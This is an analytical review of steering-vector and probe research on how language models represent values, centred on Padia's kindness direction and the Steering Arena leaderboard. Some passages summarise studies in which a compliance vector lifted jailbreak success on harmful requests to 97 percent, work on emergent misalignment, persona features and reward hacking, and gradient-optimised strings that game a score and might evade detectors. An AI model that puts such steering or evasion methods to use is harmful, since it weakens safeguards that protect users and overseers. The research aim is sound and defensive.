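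If a dilemma were the sum of its two concerns, its direction would lie in the plane that the two foundation directions span, and the share of its squared length in that plane would be 1. The measured share averaged 0.118, taking the best layer for each pair. All moral directions overlap to some extent, so the right baseline is the share in planes spanned by foundations that do not appear in the dilemma, which was 0.044. Choosing the best layer inflates the 0.118 figure, and averaging over all layers gives 0.091 against 0.039. Two related models gave similar results.

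The model's representation of a dilemma reflects the two foundations involved, but about 88 percent of the direction lies outside the plane they span. Adding the other four foundations explains little more, since all six together account for only 0.109 of it when averaged over layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself, such as the tension between two claims.

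There are also more mundane explanations for the gap. The dilemmas are small stories, while the sentences used for the foundations are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson finds signs that this difference in style accounts for some of it. Noise must account for some too, because each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs in 2,048 dimensions. Suppose every dilemma direction were the sum of two perpendicular foundation directions, but the estimated dilemma directions had a cosine of 0.6 with the true ones and the estimated foundation directions a cosine of 0.7. The measured share of each dilemma direction that the foundations account for would then be about 0.18 instead of 1. The 88 percent is therefore an upper limit on what is specific to conflict, and probably well above the true figure.

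The two foundations contributed almost equally to the part inside the plane, with an average balance of 0.486 (0.5 is exactly even). Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a sign that the model represents both claims and has not decided between them. But the probe only had to recognise a kind of dilemma, and every text of that kind mentions both concerns, so the balance would probably be near 0.5 even if the model firmly favoured one side. Testing how the model weighs the two would require pairs of answers to the same dilemma, one for each side.

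### One value expressed in two ways

Even a single value may not have a single direction. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared values a chat model expresses on its own with values it expresses because the developer's system prompt tells it to. They gave models 26,334 real user questions, once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten original values. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Within each set, the researchers took the difference in average activations between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't. This gave an "intrinsic" vector from the unprompted answers and a "prompted" vector from the prompted ones.

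For each value, the intrinsic and prompted vectors only partly overlapped. To test whether the rest of each vector mattered, Han and colleagues removed its projection onto the other and steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the remainder. They measured the effect with a standard questionnaire in which respondents rate on a six-point scale how much they resemble a described person. The full prompted vector raised the target value's score by 2.21 points on average over five languages, and its remainder still raised it by 1.62. The full intrinsic vector raised it by 1.74, but its remainder raised it by only 0.47. When the model answered in its own words, each remainder kept about half of its full vector's effect.

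To isolate what prompting adds, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values. The ten differences were similar, with a mean cosine of 0.476. Their common direction seems to have little to do with values and mostly reflects obedience to the prompt. Adding the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with system prompts that encourage compliance, raised the success rate of attacks on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 13 to 97 percent. It also made the model better at following unrelated instructions, such as using a specified gender in a translation.

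This particular contamination shouldn't affect d, because Padia didn't use instructions to express a value. But it shows that directions for ten different values can share a substantial component that comes from how a researcher elicited them. The shared format and drafting of Padia's pairs could have the same effect.

The part shared by the intrinsic and prompted vectors behaved more like a representation of the value itself. When Han and colleagues plotted the shared parts for the ten values in two dimensions, the values clustered roughly by the four quarters of Schwartz's circle. The differences between the two kinds of vector formed no such pattern.

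Padia's setting matches neither condition, because OLMo-3-32B reads finished answers that it did not write. It is a further question whether a model uses the same direction to recognise a value in a text and to express it, and the answer is important for steering with d.

### Using several vectors

An alternative to one direction is to keep a vector for each value and choose among them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) does this for advice on personal dilemmas, using 19 Schwartz values. It uses 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, in which each value has a score relative to that person's own average. A language model rates each value's relevance to the user's question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplies each relevance rating by the user's score for that value and selects the two values with the highest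 results.

Suppose a user scores 1.2 on achievement, 0.8 on self-direction and −0.4 on caring, and a question about a job abroad has relevances of 1, 0.5 and 1 to these values. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4, so the system adds the vectors for achievement and self-direction to the residual stream. For a user with the opposite priorities, it would add the vector for caring. The trade-off between values therefore depends on both the person and the question, which is not possible with the single direction d.

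In one dilemma, someone has to choose between a six-month artistic residency and staying near neighbours and a sister who rely on them. For a user who ranks achievement and self-direction highly, steering changed the model's recommendation from staying to taking the residency.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh had another language model rate how strongly each response expressed the relevant values, then computed the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's own priorities. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.131 without personalisation and 0.336 with steering. Describing the two selected values in the prompt gave 0.372, and combining that prompt with steering gave 0.478. Describing all 19 of the user's values in the prompt gave only 0.292, so selecting the relevant values worked better than describing them all. The best result, 0.522, came from replacing the steering vectors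 with small sets of extra weights trained for each value.

Alongside this improvement, a language model's rating of the responses' logic fell from 4.0 without personalisation to 3.5 with steering and 3.2 with steering and the prompt, on a five-point scale. When people rated the values in a sample of responses, the prompt alone raised the two target values by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale. They did not rate steered responses, so the evidence for the gains from steering comes only from the automatic rater.

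Users who care most about power, status and achievement benefited least from steering. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because chat models already tend to give caring and cautious advice, which steering has to counteract for these users. Steering by a fixed amount along a direction built mostly from considerate answers would presumably widen the gap between these users and the rest.

Using several vectors also creates a problem, because the system adds them together and two that point in opposite directions cancel. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge this possibility, and they limited the system to two values partly because adding more diluted the effect of each. Their training data illustrate the problem. Each scenario sets one value against another, and the vector for each value comes from contrasting the answer that expresses it with the one that doesn't. So a scenario about achievement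 and caring contributes a difference δ to the achievement vector and −δ to the caring vector. If every scenario counted only towards its two main values, the average of all the differences would be exactly zero. Padia could find a pooled direction partly because none of the 135 pairs makes one value compete with another.

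## What happens when the direction is added or subtracted

Cosines and projections describe how a model's activations are arranged when it reads finished text. Steering tests whether the model also relies on that arrangement when it writes:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activation at one layer and α is the strength. A negative α subtracts the direction.

Padia set α in proportion to the typical length of the activations at each layer. Steering Arena reports a cosine of 0.0067 between the model's neutral state and d at layer 24, so h and d are almost perpendicular. Adding a vector along d that is half as long as h therefore raises the cosine to 0.45 and makes the activation 12 percent longer. Adding one as long as h raises the cosine to 0.71 and makes the activation 42 percent longer. Steering Arena reports that the top text on the Season 2 leaderboard raised the cosine by 0.11. Steering at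 these strengths therefore produces states far from any that submitted texts produced, so the results may be weak evidence of how d works in its normal range.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* distinguishes two changes that steering methods combine: a change in the activation's angle and a change in its length. Either could affect the output, so a fair control has to use a vector of the same length as αd.

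### Readable but not used

Information can stay in the residual stream after the model has finished using it. Suppose layer 10 writes a measure of how considerate a text is into the first coordinate. Layer 25 reads that coordinate and writes a preference for gentle words into the second, and only the second coordinate affects the next word. Later layers don't erase the first coordinate, so a probe can still read considerateness from it at layer 48. Adding to the first coordinate at layer 20 makes the writing gentler, but adding to it at layer 48 has no effect on the writing because layer 25 has already run.

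A direction can also be readable at a layer that matters and still be the wrong one to push. For a small step, the change in an output quantity y, such as the log-odds of a kind word over a cruel one, is roughly

y(h + αd) − y(h) ≈ α(g·d)

where g is the gradient, which points the way y rises fastest. Reading depends on how texts differ, while steering depends on g. If two texts differ by (1, 1) and g is (0, 1), then the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) separate the texts equally well, but only the second changes the output.

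Padia found that the directions from layers 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48 all separated held-out examples perfectly, but adding them had very different effects. At layer 24, strengths of 0.5 to 1 times the activation length made the text kinder and left it coherent. At layer 32, a moderate strength worked, but a high one reversed the effect or made it unstable. At layers 40 and 48, almost nothing changed. Padia gives no separate result for layer 16. The steering strength, α, was proportional to the length of each layer's activations, so the weak effect at the late layers was not simply due to a weaker push.

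Late layers do respond to steering in other experiments. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four chat models at three quarters of their depth, which would be layer 48 in Padia's model, and strongly changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They had computed the direction at the last token before the answer. When they computed it at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, its effect on the choice of letter fell by 98 percent. Padia's directions also come from the end of a text, where no choice follows, which may be why they have so little effect in late layers.

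Padia also prompted OLMo-3-32B to choose the kinder of two continuations, presenting every pair in both orders. The model's answers were inconsistent or gave no verdict for 58 to 72 percent of the pairs. Base models do badly at such tasks, so the answers probably failed to reflect information that the activations contain.

### Adding d and subtracting it

Steering Arena originally claimed that adding d steered the model towards kindness and subtracting it steered the model towards hostility. Padia corrected the second half of that claim on 27 August 2026 and now describes d as "close to inert when subtracted". Steering Arena's new analysis compares d with eight random directions of the same length. Adding d at strength 1 increased kindness more than any of the eight did, according to both blind judges. The effect of subtracting d was within the range of the random directions for one judge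 and just outside it for the other.

The new analysis compares all steered texts with one fixed set of ratings for the unsteered ones. This matters because a judge's ratings of the same text can change. In a separate study on Steering Arena, one language-model judge rated the same 50 unsteered texts 2.77 on average when they appeared beside one set of texts and 3.39 when they appeared beside another.

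The result for adding d is encouraging, but eight random directions are too few to rule out luck. If d were no better than a random direction, it would still rank first among the nine about 11 percent of the time. With 19 random directions, that figure would be 5 percent. The second judge adds little evidence because both judges rated the same texts. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to any particular concept, so outperforming them shows only that d affects kindness more than an arbitrary push does. A direction for pleasantness or for effective advice would be a harder comparison.

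The formula for small steps gives adding and subtracting equal and opposite effects, so the asymmetry must come from the size of the steps. Suppose that adding d raises the kindness rating by 0.8 and subtracting it leaves the rating unchanged. Each effect then combines a 0.4 increase that occurs with either sign and a 0.4 change that reverses with the sign. At a tenth of the strength, the first part should shrink about a hundredfold and the second only tenfold, so the two effects should become nearly equal and opposite. Padia could test this, although detecting such small effects would take many more texts.

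When Padia subtracted d, the model rarely wrote callous text and sometimes became more considerate. Padia considers this asymmetry a finding about the model, but there are more mundane explanations. Padia kept the rejected answers plausible, so the opposite of d may point towards thoughtless or evasive advice, which would barely change a kindness score. Subtracting d also sometimes made the text degenerate, and judges are less reliable on such text. In the separate study, language-model judges agreed with a human rater about which text was kinder in 81 percent of the decided pairs when the text was coherent, but in only 42 percent when it was degenerate.

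Padia announced a blind human comparison of 200 pairs of steered and unsteered continuations, which could settle part of this question. Padia predicted that text generated with d added would clearly win against unsteered text, and that text generated with d subtracted would nearly tie with it. The project's site reports no result for this comparison. The only human rating it reports covers 54 pairs and tests placing short texts before the prompt, not adding d.

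Padia's steering results also apply only to the Season 2 direction in the base model. According to Steering Arena, Padia has not repeated the test with the Season 3 direction. Models with further training may respond differently. Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* found that a direction for cognitive biases that controlled an instruction-trained model did not transfer cleanly to a sibling trained for reasoning. Their comparisons included the instruction and reasoning versions of OLMo-3 32B.

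### Kinder text and the fifteen values

Kinder writing may not improve on all fifteen values, and the average rating could rise even if some ratings fell. For example, if steering raised the ratings on eight values by 0.6 points each, left five unchanged, and lowered privacy and accountability by 0.3 each, the average would still rise by 0.28.

A per-axis test would need new prompts for every value, including some that the unsteered model handles badly, so that steering has room to improve the responses. The model would continue each prompt four times: without steering, with d, with a random direction of the same length, and with a direction fitted to that value's own pairs. Blind judges would rate each text separately on that value, kindness and coherence. With 50 prompts per value and a correction for running fifteen tests, the text steered with d would have to beat the unsteered text on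 at least 36 of the 50 prompts to count as an improvement.

Some prompts should create a conflict between the value and warmth. For example, if a friend asks what a colleague said in confidence, a warm and chatty answer may break that confidence. If d mostly represents warmth, adding d would raise the kindness ratings on such prompts and lower the privacy ratings.

The same design could test whether the shared component affects behaviour. A researcher would fit a direction to the fourteen values other than privacy, add it to the residual stream, and check whether the model handled privacy better. An improvement would be much better evidence for a common representation than a general gain in kindness, because the direction was fitted without any privacy pairs.

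Pooling may also weaken d's effect on any one value. If the fifteen values are unrelated, d needs 3.9 times the strength of a single-value direction to have the same effect on that value. With a cosine of 0.26 between values, it needs 1.8 times the strength. Adding that much strength would be hard because the clean results at layer 24 already use pushes up to the length of the activation. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) describes this dilution in averages of several steering vectors and tries to avoid it by following the gradient of a classifier trained on activations.

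Even an improvement on all fifteen values would not prove that d represents values, because steering with a vector for something else can also change several value-related behaviours at once. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes an example in Qwen3.6-27B, a vector for the expectation that a machine will grade the answer. Steering with it changed the model's violent actions, falsehoods, Machiavellian traits and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

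### Empathy in three other models

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) offers the clearest comparison for a single value, empathy, which it defines as the willingness to leave an assigned task to help someone in need. Two language models wrote 50 pairs of responses to game-like scenarios, such as collecting coins while somebody nearby is harassed. In each pair, one response prioritized human wellbeing and the other efficiency. Cadile computed a difference-of-means direction from 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15, in three chat models: Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training.

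Detection was nearly perfect at the best layer, with an AUROC of 1.00 in Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 in Dolphin. Removing 41 empathy-related words from the test texts did not lower the score in Phi-3. But a hundred random directions had an average AUROC of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a perfect score is only about two standard deviations above the average. The two kinds of response differ so much that many random directions also distinguish them.

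Steering was less consistent. Cadile reports success in 65 percent of cases for Qwen, 62 percent for Phi-3 and 94 percent for Dolphin, but the Dolphin figure covers only additions. Subtracting the direction from Dolphin produced empty outputs, fragments of code and strings such as "move move move". In a scenario about suicide, steering succeeded in only 50 percent of cases for Qwen and Phi-3. Cadile suggests that models may resist steering in such critical situations, but their empathy was already high in this scenario, which left less room to raise it.

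Cadile also suggests that safety training might make a model more robust to steering, since Qwen stayed coherent at every strength and Dolphin did not. But Cadile steered Dolphin much harder relative to the natural gap between the two kinds of text along the direction. At layer 12 of Dolphin that gap is only 0.99, so a strength of 10 is about ten times the gap. At layer 16 of Qwen the gap is 12.3, so even the maximum strength of 20 is only 1.6 times the gap. This difference could explain why Dolphin broke down and Qwen did not, but it doesn't explain why Dolphin broke down only when Cadile subtracted the direction. Padia's results show a similar asymmetry.

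The probes from the three models also disagreed. On twelve completions that people had scored for empathy, the probes' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.71 for Phi-3, 0.18 for Dolphin and −0.06 for Qwen. Cadile attributes this to each model storing empathy in its own coordinates. But the models' activations have different lengths, so each probe must have been applied to its own model's activations, and different coordinates should not matter. The probes may instead have learned different features of the training texts. Chance is also a serious possibility, because with twelve completions a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from −0.44 to 0.68.

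### Ten values steered separately

*BACH-V* comes closer to testing each axis separately, because it steers six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters towards each of ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. Each probe was trained on passages that discuss a value in the abstract, but it also responded more to that value than to the others in stories about concrete events, such as children deciphering a hidden diary (curiosity), and in explanations of decisions. This is evidence that the models represent the values separately, at least as topics of a text.

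Steering had an effect in two of three tasks. Adding a value's direction made the models more likely to judge that an event involved the value, and more likely to choose the action that expressed it. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. In the third task, the models judged whether an abstract passage concerned the value, and their average judgment stayed at about 50 percent under steering. *BACH-V* interprets this to mean that abstract values act as stable anchors in the model.

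A simpler explanation, which *BACH-V* partly acknowledges, is how the texts were selected. The researchers kept only events and decisions on which the model was undecided, while nearly all the abstract passages were clear cases. Suppose that steering adds 1 to the log-odds of a "relevant" verdict. An undecided case then moves from 50 to 73 percent, but a case at 99.3 percent moves only to 99.8. The same change in log-odds would look large in one task and absent in the other. Reporting log-odds instead of probabilities would show whether steering really affects the tasks differently.

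Starting from undecided cases also gives steering equal room in both directions, so the choice of task may partly explain the contrast with the weak effect of subtracting d. *BACH-V* measures the effect of steering towards a value only on that value, so it can't show whether steering towards equality also changes courage. Abootorabi and colleagues did test whether steering towards one value changes others, using Schwartz's values.

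### Is there a shared negative pole?

If considerate answers share a direction, inconsiderate or harmful ones might share the opposite direction. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A single harmful direction would explain why the bad behavior spreads.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports this effect in four models and three subject areas, with 17 to 35 percent of answers misaligned. Only 7 to 27 percent of the sparse autoencoder features shifted, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became more active in every model.

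The models therefore share several features on the harmful side that rise together. Averaging the change over many answers would merge these features into one direction, just as pooling merges values. They are also unlikely to be the opposite of d, since sarcasm and roleplay are not the reverse of privacy or accountability. A researcher could check by inducing misalignment in OLMo-3-32B and measuring whether its activations move towards −d.

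*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several experiments that intervened on a "persona" direction, which represents the misaligned character that such a model seems to adopt. In one, researchers trained a model with a low-rank method, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and removed the direction throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4 percent. This suggests that the training used the persona direction in particular. But when a model with 32 billion parameters was trained on insecure code, low-rank training drew on the persona and full training on the same data did not.

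Steering a model away from the persona direction during training can increase misalignment. In a 7-billion-parameter model steered this way during full training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24 to about 51 percent. A plausible explanation is that the weights learned to compensate. Suppose fitting the data takes a projection of 3 onto the persona direction. If steering subtracts 2, training has to produce a projection of 5, and the model keeps that projection once the steering stops. Removing the component altogether leaves nothing to compensate for, and it reduced misalignment in the same setting. Each condition had only one training run, so the increase needs to be replicated.

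Steering experiments on finished models also fail to show a single shared direction. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three chat models to comply with harmful requests. This also severely worsened explicit bias and judgments about everyday morality in Llama-3.1-8B, but barely affected them in Qwen-2.5-7B. If harmfulness, bias and bad moral judgment lay along one direction, they should have changed together in both models.

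### Side effects and uneven results

*SteeringSafety* offers a model for measuring what else a vector changes. Siu and colleagues steered the models on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, then tested them on 17 datasets that also covered social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral and political judgment. They summarise the side effects as "entanglement":

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

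The average includes all datasets outside the steered category. If three scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 20 points, the entanglement is 10.

Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgment changed most, while reasoning changed by less than 2 percent. As a side effect, steering against hallucinations moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. The formula squares the changes, so it counts an improvement and an equal decline as the same. A test of Padia's fifteen values would need to record whether each value improved or declined, since the aim is to improve all of them.

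An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-chat towards 36 behaviours and measured the change in its preference between two answers. Steering worked on average, but it moved the preference the wrong way for about a third of the samples, with a range of 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour. If the changes follow a bell curve, a failure rate of one third means the average effect is only 0.43 standard deviations. Adding d could likewise make the text less kind on many prompts, even though Padia found an average gain in kindness.

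Braun and colleagues found two measures that predict which behaviours respond well to steering. One is how closely the differences between individual pairs of activations align with the steering vector. The other is how far apart the positive and negative activations are along that vector, relative to their spread. Padia could compute both for each of the fifteen values, without generating any text, to predict which values d is most likely to fail on.

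Estimating a stable vector also takes a fair amount of data. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, 100 pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the 500-pair vector, and the easiest behaviours to steer needed fewer. By this standard, Padia has about enough pairs for one behaviour but far too few for fifteen values.

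### Gains that follow the answer's label

Many steering studies measure success by the answer letter a model chooses, which makes it hard to tell whether the vector controls the letter or its meaning. Gao and colleagues tested this with NormBank, a collection of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected in a particular setting. They computed directions with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters while keeping the directions fixed. If a vector built to favour "expected" still favours C when C means "normal", it controls the letter.

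Steering mostly followed the answer letters rather than their meanings. With the original letters, it moved the models' preference, measured in log-probability, by 4.63 towards the target. With A reassigned to expected, B to taboo and C to normal, the shift was still 3.00 towards the original letters but −0.33 towards the original meanings. Across all five reassignments, the shift ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 by letter and from −0.97 to 2.18 by meaning.

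The gradient g helps explain this. Gao and colleagues used gradients to find the few dimensions in which a small step changes the choice of letter. The part of the steering vector in those dimensions made up 15 percent of its squared length but kept 96 percent of its effect on the choice of letter. The rest of the vector had almost none of that effect, though it may contain much of what distinguishes the texts.

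The problem is not universal. In a more detailed test that also varied the order of the options, Qwen followed the options' meaning more than their letters. The four models overall did the same on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good. This dataset is closer to Padia's subject, so the result gives some reason for optimism about steering values.

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a similar problem in arithmetic. It reports a subspace that represented the answer a model was about to give, but looked like a representation of truth because intervening on it could turn the model's wrong verdicts on calculations into right ones. On new examples, a probe in that subspace for the model's own verdict was perfect, while a probe for the correct verdict performed at chance.

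Gao and colleagues also compared multiple-choice scores with free writing, using published vectors for two Llama-2 chat models. The refusal vector made the models choose refusing answers much more often but did not increase refusals in open-ended replies. The sycophancy vector raised sycophancy in free text (+1.11 on the judges' scale) but not on multiple choice (−0.48). Padia's steering check uses free continuations, so answer letters can't explain its result. The figures from Braun and colleagues and the decisions in *BACH-V* come from fixed options and may not predict how the same vectors would affect a model's writing.

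## Moving the score with short texts

Steering adds d to the residual stream directly, whereas players on Steering Arena's public leaderboard try to move the model's activations along d using only input text. The leaderboard therefore tests how well d measures values. If texts unrelated to human values reach the top, a high projection onto d is weak evidence of those values elsewhere too.

### How an entry gets its score

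A player submits a short text, s. The server puts it before each of 16 fixed neutral prompts, runs OLMo-3-32B, and reads the activation R at the last token. In Season 2, which used layer 24 alone, the score was

score(s) = average over prompts p of [cos(R(s + p), d) − cos(R(p), d)]

where s + p is the text followed by the prompt. With only two prompts, a text that raised the cosine from 0.007 to 0.047 on one and from 0.006 to 0.036 on the other would score 0.035, the average of 0.040 and 0.030. Because the formula uses cosines and not projections, a text gains nothing by making the activations longer. The most positive scores lead the "pro-human" board and the most negative lead the "anti-human" board.

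The last token belongs to the neutral prompt, so the submitted text influences it only through attention, whereas Padia fitted d to the last tokens of finished answers. The score measures how a text changes the model's processing of what follows, not how considerate the text itself is.

The top text in Padia's published calibration for Season 2 raised the cosine between the activation and d by 0.0355 from its neutral level of 0.0067, which reduced the angle from 89.6 to 87.6 degrees. Steering Arena describes such shifts as large for this axis, although they look tiny.

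Many entries score as their meaning would suggest. When Padia first analysed the board, which then had about 170 entries, the leading pro-human entry began "You will answer with the understanding that human beings are infinitely valuable", and the leading anti-human one included a promise of "cold contempt and impatience". But the string ".) {}" scored higher than "be kind and honest", and so did a smiling emoticon followed by a row of curly brackets. Some readable texts also rank in an unexpected order. In Season 2, "You are two months old" scored −0.0317, making it more anti-human by this measure than an explicit instruction to be cruel, which scored −0.0274.

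### How much of the shift lies along d

Padia first hypothesized that the symbol strings push the activation a long way in an arbitrary direction, and that some of this movement falls along d by chance. To test this, Padia derived a specificity score, z, which compares the movement along d with the movement expected along a random direction.

Let δᵢ be the change in the activation for prompt i, after scaling the activations with and without the text to length one. The score is then δ̄·d, where δ̄ is the average of the 16 changes. In H dimensions, the dot product of δᵢ with a random direction averages zero and has a standard deviation of ‖δᵢ‖/√H. If r is the typical length of the changes (their root mean square), then

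z = (δ̄·d) / (r/√H) = √H · cos(δ̄, d) · coherence

where coherence is ‖δ̄‖/r. It is 1 if the text moves all 16 activations in the same way, and close to 0 if the changes cancel out. Neither the cosine nor the coherence can exceed 1, so with H = 5,120 the ceiling for z is √5,120, or 71.6.

Ranking by z moved ".) {}" up from 17th to 10th and the single word "hell" up from 69th to 20th, although Padia had expected the symbol strings to fall. Padia concluded that such texts move all 16 prompts coherently and partly along d.

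The first explanation seems to be wrong. Since z is the score multiplied by √H and divided by r, an entry can rise only if it moves the activation less than other entries do for the same score. But this doesn't show that ".) {}" has anything to do with human values. Coherence doesn't show meaning either, because putting the same odd characters before every prompt could cause the same odd shift every time. The correlation between z and the score across the entries on the board was 0.934, so Padia learned little from z beyond what the score had already shown.

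No entry on that board had a z above 2.0. If all 170 texts had shifted the model coherently in random directions, about four would have passed 2.0 by chance. That comparison is slightly too strict, because r/√H is the spread expected for a single prompt, while the score averages 16 prompts. The average shift has a spread of ‖δ̄‖/√H across random directions, so z divided by the coherence is a fairer measure. At a coherence of 0.5, a z of 2.0 would be four standard deviations from chance.

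The low values of z also imply that these texts change a great deal besides the position along d. An entry with a score of 0.03 and a z of at most 2.0 must have an r of at least 0.03 × 71.6 / 2.0, or 1.07. For vectors of length one, that is a turn of about 65 degrees, while the tilt towards d is less than two degrees. A sincere request for kindness would also change much besides the position along d, including the topic, the tone and the likely next word. A text that really is about human values can therefore have a low z.

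Random directions are a weak comparison because activations vary much more along some directions than others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also uses directions fitted to shuffled labels as a control. Directions fitted this way to Padia's 135 pairs would reflect the pairs' vocabulary, format and workplace subjects, but not the consistent contrast between better and worse answers. If ".) {}" scored as far from zero on those directions as it does on d, its place on the board would not be evidence about values.

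### The same texts in two Llama models

A transfer test is Padia's best evidence that the score reflects more than the quirks of one model. Padia extracted new directions from the same 135 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, then scored 80 leaderboard entries on all three models. The rank correlations between models were 0.45 to 0.61. Padia chose 60 of the 80 entries from the two ends of the leaderboard, which probably raised these correlations because models rank extreme entries more consistently than middling ones.

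| Entries | Same sign in both Llama models | Rank correlation, OLMo-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 pro-human | 33% | −0.45 |
| 20 from the middle | 0% | About 0 |
| Top 30 anti-human | 80% | 0.43 |

Padia expected prose to transfer and symbols not to, but symbol strings kept their sign about as often as prose did. One string of brackets had a similar score on Llama. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported a related result in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of short passages that two models could translate back. Five other models then answered questions about the garbled passages with 80 percent accuracy on average, compared with 98 percent for the originals and 54 percent for shuffled words mixed with special characters. Base models could also use garbled text, though less reliably. However, the garbled passages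 still contained many fragments of the original words, so they are only partly comparable to a string of brackets.

The clearer divide was between the two boards. "Humans are evil" had similar negative scores on all three models. The winning entries about infinitely valuable human beings scored around +0.03 on OLMo-3-32B but went negative on Llama-3.1-70B. Padia thinks models represent contempt more similarly than they represent its opposite, and that the pro-human extreme may mix with instruction-following, flattery or politeness in ways that differ from model to model. Since OLMo-3-32B is a base model, Padia suspects the difference comes from pretraining text, but is not very confident.

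If signs were random and independent, each entry would have a one in four chance of keeping its sign in both Llama models, and there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that none of the 20 middle entries did. Something systematic must have flipped them, unless Padia counted scores near zero as having no sign. A constant offset might explain the percentages more simply. Putting almost any text before the prompts might lower the score slightly in the Llama models but raise it slightly in OLMo-3-32B. The middle entries and many pro-human ones would then change sign, while most anti-human ones would keep theirs, even if all three models ranked the texts identically. Two unrelated control texts, nonsense syllables and fluent Italian, did score slightly above zero on OLMo-3-32B, at 0.0071 and 0.0014. Padia could check for an offset by subtracting the average score of such texts in each model.

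The rank correlations also differ between the boards, and an offset would not affect them. With 30 entries in each group, the 95 percent intervals are roughly −0.70 to −0.11 for the pro-human group and 0.08 to 0.68 for the anti-human group. These intervals are wide, and they should probably be wider, because players often submit variants of a successful entry.

Selection must account for some of the failures to transfer. An entry reaches the top partly because of what the models share and partly because of what is peculiar to OLMo-3-32B. If the two parts vary equally, the correlation between models is 0.5, and a text two standard deviations above average on OLMo-3-32B should be only one above average on Llama. This applies to both boards, so it can't explain the difference between them unless players tuned their pro-human entries harder. Selection of this kind also moves the correlation within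 a group towards zero, but not below it. The correlation of −0.45 looks more like the result of a mixture, in which phrases that players had refined against OLMo-3-32B ranked first and plainer texts that transfer better ranked just below them.

Padia's reading is therefore possible but not established. Both comparison models are Llamas, so the test is closer to one replication than two. A better test would use kind and contemptuous sentences that were written in advance and not selected by score.

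*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) reports a different kind of asymmetry in how Gemma 4 12B, an instruction-trained model, judges a whistleblower's motives. The study compared the model's ratings with probe readings of its activations, on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. When the whistleblower reported a colleague internally, the rating for intent to harm did not differ reliably from its probe reading (−0.02 against 0.10), but the rating for concern for others was far above its probe reading (0.79 against 0.05). A model may therefore handle goodwill differently from malice, although this result comes from a single chat model and does not measure agreement between models.

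The transfer and steering tests also show opposite asymmetries. The anti-human texts are the ones that transfer, but in steering, adding d made the model's writing kinder while subtracting it did little. If contempt has a more widely shared representation, subtracting d does not seem to be a good way to control it.

### Optimised entries and additional layers

Jesse Li later topped the pro-human board with unreadable strings that outscored everything people had written. Li found them through automated search with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a published method that uses a model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The Season 2 winner scored +0.1077, about 2.7 times the +0.0403 scored by the best readable entry, a plain instruction to be kind. According to Steering Arena, Li's results suggest that the score grows with the number of optimised tokens and with the logarithm of the number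 of candidates tried. If so, a high score may mostly reflect the amount of searching.

The winner scored highly because it moved the activation along d in particular, not just because it moved it a long way. The nonsense syllables and the Italian text moved the activation by amounts within 28 percent of the winner's, but both scored close to zero.

Such entries may be detectable from the model's activations. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for strings that make a model continue in the same way as a given natural prompt. These strings relied on rare tokens. A linear classifier using only a few dimensions of the activations could distinguish them from natural text with high accuracy, even though both kinds of prompt led to similar outputs. A leaderboard could use such a classifier to flag optimised entries, but a search could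 then look for entries that also evade the classifier.

Padia's remedy was Season 3's move from layer 24 to a band of four layers, over which the ranked score now averages the shift. A second score, which doesn't affect the ranking, uses the more widely spaced layers 15, 23, 31 and 39, each with its own direction, and takes the lowest cosine:

second score = average over p of [lowest cos(R(s + p), d) − lowest cos(R(p), d)]

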